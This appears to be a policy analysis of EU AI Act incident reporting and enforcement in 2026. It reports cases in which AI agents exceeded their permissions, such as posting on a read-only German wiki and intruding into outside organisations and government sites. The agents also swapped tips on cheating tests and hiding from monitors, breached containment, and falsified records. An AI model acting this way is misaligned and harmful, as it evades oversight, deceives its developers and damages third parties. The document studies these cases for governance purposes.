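The difference comes from how California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories did not apply because they require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

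In July, they thought the breach might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. They considered the increased risk of catastrophe the hardest to establish, because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. They were also unsure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found falsified records, which strengthens the case for deception, but the breach would have to meet all the conditions at once.

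Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether such conditions apply. Even when California's law requires a report, it requires little more than a date and a short summary, far less than the Commission's template does. They suggest that US authorities could learn about such incidents from Brussels, through the AI Act's provision for sharing confidential information with countries outside the EU.

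## Incidents not formally reported, or where accounts conflict

Besides the Hugging Face breach, there were other incidents in 2026 in which an American company's models went beyond the limits of a task. It is harder to establish whether the AI Office received a formal report of the incidents below.

| Incident | Who made it public | When the company knew | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
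| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, 11 September | Unclear | None by 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, spring to summer | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Weeks earlier, according to Reuters | Accounts conflict |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations | Anthropic, late July | By late July at the latest | Unknown, though Anthropic informed the Commission |
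| Anthropic's models on US government and police websites, May to August | Anthropic, 9 October | Late September for one incident | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | Google, 18 September | Probably by late July | Unknown |

### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers share packages of code. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws.

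A week after the researchers' disclosure, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. This is the only one of these incidents for which the Commission has clearly confirmed that no formal report was submitted.

Euractiv and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both describe the report as required by EU rules. But Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If OpenAI's account is right, its agents did roughly what any visitor could do. If the researchers are right, the agents were trying to carry out an attack, but a failed attempt may not "lead to" any of the harms the Act lists.

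The Code's deadlines run from when OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement, but that date is unclear. If it learned about RubyGems only from the researchers, it had nothing to report before September. In that case, if the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report was due by 16 September, two days before Euractiv published the Commission's confirmation.

### The German wiki

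DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used the site as a private message board for about two months. They exchanged tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding their behaviour from the people monitoring them. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

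OpenAI's agents had permission to read a website but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They got around that restriction and left about 18,000 messages. In Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*, the site's owner compared the experience to an old-fashioned attack by internet trolls.

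The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, made the case public on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident.

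The researchers also found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki. They inferred that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats the case as one that OpenAI's monitoring missed. But if the researchers are right, OpenAI eventually noticed and chose not to tell the public.

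Accounts conflict on what OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered questions about the wiki at a press briefing. Reuters, Nolan and The Brussels Times reported that OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on the hijacked website, which Euronews (2026) called a "formal incident report". Eleven days later, in its article on RubyGems, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

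More outlets support Reuters' version, but they all seem to rely on what Regnier said that day, so they are not independent confirmations. AFP's story, published in Deccan Chronicle as *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), quotes him as saying "We have indeed received an incident report". That sentence does not name the wiki, and the AI Office already had OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, so he could have meant that report. But he then said "We're looking into it", which would be an odd way to describe a report on a breach that OpenAI had disclosed seven weeks earlier.

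Euractiv's article is more recent, and its reporter had just been in touch with the Commission about another of OpenAI's missing reports. But the article does not attribute the sentence about the wiki to a spokesperson. It links instead to a Euractiv story about Regnier's 7 September remark that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Both versions may therefore come from the same briefing.

Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI may have added the wiki incident to its Hugging Face report instead of filing a separate one, which the Code allows for similar incidents. The Commission probably had something in writing about the wiki by 7 September, but the public evidence does not show whether it was a formal report on that incident.

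Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Officials knew about the wiki before the public did if OpenAI sent the report in August, but they could have read about the incident in the news first if OpenAI sent it between 4 and 7 September.

### Anthropic's models

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Commission officials said Anthropic had "informed" them before it told the public. That could mean anything from a phone call to a formal incident report, and neither side has said which. Anthropic later published a report on the incidents, which *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) calls comprehensive. The AI Office may therefore have known more than the public for only a short time.

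On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

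In the other incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. Even if Anthropic had reported it on the day of detection, officials would have gone uninformed for about two months.

Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the US government. No public record shows what it told the AI Office about either incident. It may have considered them American matters, since the websites belonged to American authorities. But the duty in Article 55, as act legal quotes it, covers "serious incidents" with no stated limit on where they occur.

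*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Officials would have had little need to ask for the number if they had already received a report on every incident, though they may have wanted to check the companies' earlier statements.

### Google's Gemini

Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model found information online and guessed login details, treating the systems as part of the test. Fischer and Presta write that an outside lab ran the test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

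If that is right, Google probably knew about the intrusions by late July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs. It may have reported them to the AI Office then without disclosing them publicly, which the Code allows, or it may have reported them in September or not at all. Neither Google nor the Commission has publicly confirmed a report.

The AI Office could have known about this incident further ahead of the public than any of the others. If Google met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, officials knew about the intrusions well over a month before they became public.

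### Misbehaviour without measurable harm

As far as anyone knows, most of the incidents above led to none of the harms that make an incident serious under the Act, so a company could argue it had nothing to report.

That argument is weakest for the intrusions by Claude and Gemini. Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and entering three organisations' systems without permission looks like such a breach. They could still dispute that it was serious if the models took little and damaged nothing. Meta, which has not signed the Code, would have a stronger argument in such a case. Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, is not binding.

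The wiki incident is a harder case because the agents defied a restriction, but there is no evidence that they stole anything or did any measurable harm. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment rather than a security incident, and that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) objects that OpenAI had already signed one such standard, the Code, but concedes that the incident does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories.

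There are practical reasons to keep the threshold high. BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, argued that incident reporting should focus on serious harms, such as those that materially affect people's health or disrupt critical infrastructure. Minor misbehaviour is too common to report case by case. Anthropic found a rate below 0.01% for Claude Fable 5.1, but a million monitored cases could still produce nearly 100 events. If every company reported all such events, the AI Office would struggle to pick out the important ones.

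On the other hand, a rule that applies only after serious harm is of little use against loss of control, because the first signs of that risk will probably come from incidents that hurt nobody. Regnier seemed to see the wiki as one of these signs, saying "We have seen many losses of control recently". Euronews listed misalignment among the serious incidents that companies must report, though the Act's definition does not mention it.

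Under a narrow reading, officials can also miss warning signs such as the wiki. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had coordinated in much the same way on a different message board. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by June and had reported it, officials could have asked whether its agents had other ways to coordinate. Officials could not yet have forced OpenAI to act, and OpenAI may not have known in time, but reports are more useful when they arrive before serious harm occurs.

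Euractiv concluded from OpenAI's choices that the company may be interpreting its reporting requirements fairly narrowly. The Hugging Face incident appears to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, and it is the only one that all accounts agree OpenAI reported.

US agencies proposed a different test in voluntary guidance in October. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not those actions cause damage or affect anyone outside the company. The wiki incident would probably qualify, since the agents posted messages when they had permission only to read. Ordinary mistakes would not, which partly answers the worry about too many reports.

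### Models still in testing

Even a clear threshold for harm would not settle which models the duty covers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around when a product reaches the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing, even if it has interacted with real systems.

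The Commission told Soares that providers' duty to assess and mitigate risks applies throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. This does not quite settle when a company must report an incident, though the Code's commitment on incidents is just as broad.

Outsiders cannot tell which side of this dispute applies to the wiki case. The Next Web notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents ran on a model already on the market.

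### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, eleven days after promising one, and disclosed several other cases of misalignment in the same post. In late 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at the company. Euractiv describes the new framework as an internal arrangement meant to speed up incident reporting, but gives no deadlines.

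The framework could help outsiders more than the AI Office, because it commits OpenAI to reporting a kind of event that may fall below the Act's threshold. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it, and it does not replace a formal report to the AI Office. Two days after OpenAI published the framework, Euractiv reported that the Commission still had no formal report on RubyGems.

In another incident, according to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. A good framework would have to fix both problems. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Commission's template already allows preliminary reports.

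### What the AI Office depends on companies to notice

A company formally reports an incident to the AI Office only if it notices the incident and then classifies it as reportable. Noticing can take a long time, as the false tip in Philadelphia shows. OpenAI seems not to have treated the wiki incident as reportable, at least for a while, because it had classified it as misalignment. The company makes this decision itself and could face a fine or bad publicity, so it has a reason not to report doubtful cases.

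Outside researchers can make up for some of this, as they did for the wiki and RubyGems. But the wiki was a public website where anyone could read the agents' messages, and about half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Researchers have no comparable way to find an intrusion into a company's private systems. The victim might detect it, but may not know that an AI model was responsible or whose model it was.

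An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, makes a similar complaint about the Act as a whole. The signatories, who include several civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these declarations independently, such as those about computing power or test results. That would help with Model Reports, but it would not let officials verify incidents that nobody has mentioned.

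### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise defines an incident as an event that "did or could have caused harm". Under such a rule, if the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI would have had to report the RubyGems attempt even if it failed.

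The main difficulty is that almost any misbehaviour "could have" caused harm in different circumstances. The AI Office would need a narrower definition or a short form for less serious events. Otherwise it would risk getting too many reports, the problem that makes a high threshold attractive. Companies would still decide what counts as a near miss, so the proposal would reduce their discretion but not remove it.

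GovAI's proposed safe harbour for early and candid reports deals with companies' incentives more directly. Hoefer explains that companies might otherwise hold back because a candid report, which sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules.

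A European safe harbour might do little to reassure an American company, because a promise by the AI Office not to use a report as grounds for a fine would not bind a court in California. Too generous a safe harbour would also let a company escape the consequences of a failure it should have prevented by reporting it first.

Fischer and Presta, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, are more concerned with the law itself. They argue that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover even the Hugging Face breach. If so, one remedy would be to add cybersecurity breaches to the definition, which would bind Meta as well as the signatories. But this still wouldn't cover the wiki incident, because the agents there misused a site that was open to everyone.

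Shorter deadlines would not close that gap either. Fischer and Presta note that starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but under essentially the same narrow definition as California. They also note that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. The AI Office would then depend less on the companies, because a victim could report an incident and name the model's developer, which Hugging Face could not do when it disclosed its breach. However, an agent that evades other controls may also remove or falsify its identifying information. The agents on the wiki were easy to trace partly because so many of them had included OpenAI's name in their own names.

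## The first formal requests for information, August 2026

The AI Office can ask companies for information they leave out of their submissions. For the first year it could ask only informally, but on 24 August 2026 it used its new enforcement powers for the first time and sent providers formal requests for information. A company that gives a misleading answer to such a request risks a fine.

### A year of informal talks

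Before August the AI Office relied mainly on its technical compliance dialogues with providers. No public record shows what anyone said in them, so outsiders rely on a few remarks from participants. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach then as very cooperative. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some providers over the previous months. The informal questions covered at least copyright, and some companies ignored them without penalty.

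The talks went on after the formal powers began. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* summarises an AI Office FAQ that said they would continue after August and, if anything, intensify. Talks are useful to a regulator because an official can follow up a vague answer at once, and an engineer may explain something in conversation that a lawyer would cut from a letter.

Companies may have become more guarded since August because the officials they talk to can now start a case against them. Euronews (2026) reported in July that leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had favoured the UK's AI Security Institute for evaluating their models because it has no regulatory power.

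### From a request to a recall

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over providers, and the AI Office exercises them. The table shows what a company risks at each step.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| First request (Article 91) | Ask for documents or answers by a deadline | A second request if it stays silent; a fine if its answer is false, incomplete or misleading |
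| Second request (Article 91) | Repeat the demand | A fine for silence as well as for a wrong answer |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | A fine for refusing access |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine for disobeying, and the loss of the EU market for that model |

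Article 101 caps every fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office headed its August letters "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term, and there the Commission can fine a company for a misleading reply to a simple request but not for ignoring one. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which companies are legally required to answer the first request, but the Commission sends a second before fining them for not answering. Article 101 of the AI Act does not distinguish between first and second requests,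 so the Commission may be able to fine a company without sending a second one.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the fines cover false, incomplete and misleading answers as well as breaches of the Act's main duties. A company that isn't sure of its facts is probably safer asking for more time than guessing. The word "incomplete" could matter most in practice, because a company that answers every question truthfully but leaves out an incident may still be fined if someone discovers the omission.

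Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can demand access through an API, the interface that software developers use, or by other means, including source code. For a compliance check, the Commission must first make a formal request under Article 91, because poor answers to informal questions do not satisfy the condition.

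Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to fulfil its duties under the Act without first testing its models. But it can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. A company's own documents are not enough, however alarming they are. Before the Commission requires anything, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

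Officials have made a point of mentioning the Commission's most severe power. Before August, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told members of the European Parliament that the Commission could restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases", Agence Europe reported. On 11 September, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier went further, saying it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He added that it was high time for providers to get their house in order. There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 or 93 against anyone.

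### What the AI Office asked in August

The August requests came in two sets. The first was about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure around them, above all to stop people or AI systems from stealing a model.
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access companies give to external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
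- **Monitoring:** how companies keep track of the way people use a model after its release.

The second set asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, partly because training-data summaries were missing. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects every provider to have already worked out whether its models fall under the AI Act's rules and to have appointed an EU representative if it needs one. These are basic matters, which suggests that some of the requests went to companies far from the frontier.

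The safety questions cover subjects on which little information is public, particularly security. But they overlap with the Model Report required by the Code, in which a signatory must describe its defences against theft and the access it gave outside evaluators. A signatory that had already submitted a thorough report could have answered much of the request by referring to it. The AI Office therefore stood to learn most from companies that had not signed the Code, such as Meta, and from signatories whose reports were thin or missing.

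### Who received the requests

Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, and said others had not because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. She did not name the recipients of either set of requests. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

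Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports a similar explanation from Regnier, that the requests had gone mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. In mid-September the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, only that it was in close contact with both. If Regnier's explanation is right, the two companies at the centre of the summer's incidents may not have received the August questions on safety.

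The Commission has since confirmed that it sent both companies requests about the incidents. The table shows what is public about the main American developers.

| Company | August request on safety | August request on copyright | Later request on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unclear | Unconfirmed | Confirmed by the Commission |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Unconfirmed | Confirmed by the Commission |
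| Google | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No public sign |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No public sign |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No public sign |

Google's entry in the last column is odd, because a Gemini model also entered three companies' systems during a test. The AI Office may have asked Google about this informally, or may have been satisfied with what Google had already told it.

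### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The news agency dpa reported on 9 October, in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. On the same day, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel with a speech. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) quotes from that speech and from one she gave in Dublin on 14 October.

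In the speech to the panel, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She described their subjects much as she had in August, except for the security questions. She had earlier presented these as mainly about theft, and now said they included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The requests may have covered this from the start, but by October it was the aspect that mattered politically.

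The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen also said on 9 October that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents. In Dublin she said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. She again did not name any companies. Euronews reported on the day of the Dublin speech that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

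The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests in writing on 25 November. The AI Office had asked both companies about every containment breach by their models, whether any breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result. According to a news report that Uuk summarises, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

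The AI Office seems to have sent these questions in more than one round. The Commission writes that the Scientific Panel has contributed questions since its meeting on 9 October, but dpa was already reporting a demand for information that day. The November report that Uuk summarises also refers to "additional" information.

The AI Office could learn more from the question about every breach of containment than from any of the others. A company has to list even the incidents it considered too minor to report, or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. OpenAI, for example, would find it harder to leave out an episode it had classified as misalignment rather than a security incident.

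The companies' answers still depend on what counts as breaching containment. The term clearly covers an agent that breaks out of a sealed test environment. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that has permission to read websites and finds a way to post on them, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki. If the AI Office did not define the term, a company could define it narrowly and argue that its answer was complete.

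### Why the earlier documents were insufficient

According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and the office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient. The Commission has not publicly confirmed this. Constantin, who relays the account, notes that The Next Web had not verified it independently. But the account fits the office's stated policy of using its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

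If the account is right, both companies had delivered something, but it lacked the information officials wanted. How much this shows about the quality of earlier deliveries depends on which documents Euronews meant, and there are at least two possibilities.

They may have been papers about the incidents themselves. If so, the judgement is not very surprising, because the companies were still investigating and had no duty to volunteer every detail. It would still be revealing in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, so the AI Office could have read that account and evidently still had questions.

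The documents may also have included Model Reports or Frameworks, which signatories send under the voluntary Code. That would be more serious, because reports that left officials unsure how two of the most safety-conscious developers contain their models would be either less detailed than the Code requires or too general to be useful.

A document can also meet the Code's requirements without containing everything the AI Office later wants to know. A Model Report written in April could not have shown whether an incident in July affected any European organisation. The Euronews account is therefore weak evidence that either company broke a commitment. It is better evidence that the AI Office still lacked full information about the summer's incidents as late as autumn 2026, despite months of close contact with both companies.

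### The replies

According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". The length, arrival dates and contents of the replies are not public. The Commission also has not said whether all of the more than 30 companies that received copyright questions have responded, or whether it has had to send anyone a second request.

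Bloomberg also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them in December or January. The spokesperson did not confirm this and said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". If the report is right, the replies may have failed to reassure officials or confirmed their suspicions, or the Commission may have planned to investigate whatever the companies answered.

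### Staff and expertise

The AI Office needs staff who can understand the documents it requests. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

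Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That would roughly double the safety unit if they all joined it. But in late September The New York Times still put the unit at about 40 people. The recruits may not have arrived, they may work elsewhere, or the 38 may have been the existing staff.

Thirty-six people could read every Model Report that American companies send, but checking the reports would take much more work. METR needed three people and six days at OpenAI to investigate only part of the Hugging Face breach. If the AI Office examined every incident from the summer as closely, it would have little time for anything else.

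The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing and evaluation of models, according to Mätzler. It can also call on the Scientific Panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The European Commission appoints panel members for renewable two-year terms, and they have signed declarations of confidentiality. Few regulators have access to comparable expertise, and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the AI Office has begun to use it.

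The panel can also push the AI Office to act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a simple majority of members can issue an alert about a model. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or require measures. The panel has not publicly issued an alert. At its meeting on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. They have other jobs, mostly at universities, so they can advise on difficult questions but can't replace permanent staff.

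The whistleblower channel may be the best check on whether an answer is complete. Officials can't tell from a company's reply alone what it omits, but an employee who worked on the model might. OpenAI employees anonymously described to Reuters pressure to keep quiet about the German wiki. Similar sources would help the AI Office, but it is unknown whether anyone has used the channel. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune.

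The AI Office has less of a record of testing models itself. The one evaluation it has publicly described dates from July 2025, before it had any powers. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), it was one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes that tested agents' cybersecurity skills. This joint exercise did not check whether a company had complied with the law. The office has also published the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

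ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to two newer models by September, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Cornelißen reports that it was testing both. Pisonero Hernández describes ENISA as supporting the AI Office's parent department in the Commission, so the results may reach the people who assess the companies' filings. At least in Anthropic's case, the access began with an offer from the company. The AI Office could not count on such an offer for a model that a company did not want to share.

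### Criticism of the pace

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has said that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like. He also considers the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-moving technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises his remarks and the New York Times article on the safety unit. The newspaper found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement and that the AI Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

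The civil society groups and Stuart Russell who signed an open letter to EU leaders want the Commission to follow the requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. Requests alone do not make a model safer. If companies come to expect nothing more than requests, they have less reason to answer the next one candidly.

The critics had reason to worry, but in autumn 2026 it was too early to conclude that they were right. The AI Office had held its powers for only a few months, and it would struggle to defend a fine in court without first gathering evidence and hearing the company. The law also largely requires this order, because the Commission can't evaluate a model for compliance until it has asked for information and found the answer insufficient.

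The stronger complaint is about which companies received the requests. If the AI Office sent none to its regular dialogue partners in August, it waited until about October to formally question OpenAI and Anthropic, more than two months after both had disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations. The law did not require that delay. In an analysis summarised by the Future of Life Institute, Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, warned before August that the office's early choices, including how differently it treats signatories of the Code, would affect how seriously companies take it.

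A formal investigation would answer some critics, but the summer's incidents would make a difficult first case. The Hugging Face breach took place during testing, which the Act may not cover, and several weeks before the AI Office could enforce the rules. The Commission might find it easier to penalise a misleading answer to its questions, because the companies wrote those answers after the enforcement powers took effect.

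## What Brussels is told about unreleased models

A Model Report is due when a model goes on sale, and by then its developer has usually been using it for some time. Arnold and Llerena expect AI companies to be the first to use their own models, and they expect the models used internally to be generally more capable than those the public can buy. They think the gap may grow as AI speeds up the research behind the next models. They also note that companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards. If the AI Office learned only about released models, it would always be some months behind the frontier.

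EU law does require companies to tell Brussels about some models earlier, but not to tell it much.

### The notice of a new model

Under Article 52, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the compute threshold or the company learns that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies can usually tell before training starts whether a model will pass, because they set aside the computing power for a large run in advance. A company whose early estimate falls below the threshold must track its compute and notify the Commission if that changes.

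The notice should include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company arrived at it. The guidelines don't call for the company to say what it expects the model to be able to do, what it will use the model for or when it plans to release it.

A company that disputes the classification has to send more information than a company that accepts it. It should describe the capabilities the model has or will probably have, for instance with forecast test scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly argue that their flagship models are not among the most advanced, so they probably send the shorter notice.

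If a company doesn't notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can itself place the model in the systemic-risk tier and fine the company. But it first has to find out that the model exists, which is difficult if the company has never sold it or mentioned it in public.

### A training run in 2027

Suppose an American company plans to train a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 6.2 × 10^25 operations, about six times the threshold. The company has signed the Code and plans to sell the model in the EU from September.

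| Date in 2027 | At the company | What Brussels receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | It finishes the plan and the compute estimate | Nothing yet |
| 18 January | The two weeks for the notice run out | The figure of 6.2 × 10^25 and the method behind it |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts | Nothing |
| 15 February | The run passes 10^25 operations | Nothing, unless this is the company's first such model; it must then approve a Framework by now and send it within five business days |
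| 2 May | Pre-training ends | Nothing |
| June | Staff start using the model for coding and research | Nothing |
| 1 September | The model goes on sale in the EU | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 September | | The full Model Report, if the AI Office accepted a delay |

In this example, the AI Office learns of the model two weeks before training starts and more than seven months before the release. The public may not hear of it until the summer. But the notice contains little beyond the model's size. From June to August, the company's staff use the model every day, and the company does not have to send the Office any more documents unless there is a serious incident.

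The size of a training run also only partly predicts what the model will be able to do, because companies can improve a model a great deal after pre-training. If the company built three much stronger versions from this run in 2028, the January 2027 notice would cover them all, because the Commission counts them as one model.

### Assessments during development

Signatories of the Code must also assess a model during development. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must run lighter tests throughout and a full risk assessment immediately before release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the Code's risk process applies to every major decision, including whether to start a large training run. The company in the example should therefore consider the risks in January and test the model several times before September.

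The company keeps the results, however. If a test in June showed that the model could break into well-protected computer systems, the company would have to compare this with the tiers in its Framework and act on it, but the AI Office might not read about it until September. Officials could ask earlier, since they would at least know from the notice that the model exists.

The forecast in the Framework and the six-month plans in each Model Report give officials some idea of what is coming. If the company had released another model in March 2027, the report on that model should already have described, in general terms, what the company would be able to sell in September. But these are plans and forecasts, which a company can keep vague.

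Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report at regular intervals instead of around each release. A model that staff had used since June would then appear in the next report, whether or not the company planned to sell it. The Code's six-monthly updates, by contrast, cover only models already on the market. Arnold and Llerena also cite METR's argument that regular reporting removes an incentive to rush risk assessments before a launch.

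Arnold and Llerena also mention American state laws under which states collect information from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. Some of these laws restrict what the states may share. An Illinois agency could therefore hold a document about an unreleased model that the AI Office has no automatic right to see.

### Whether the Act applies before release

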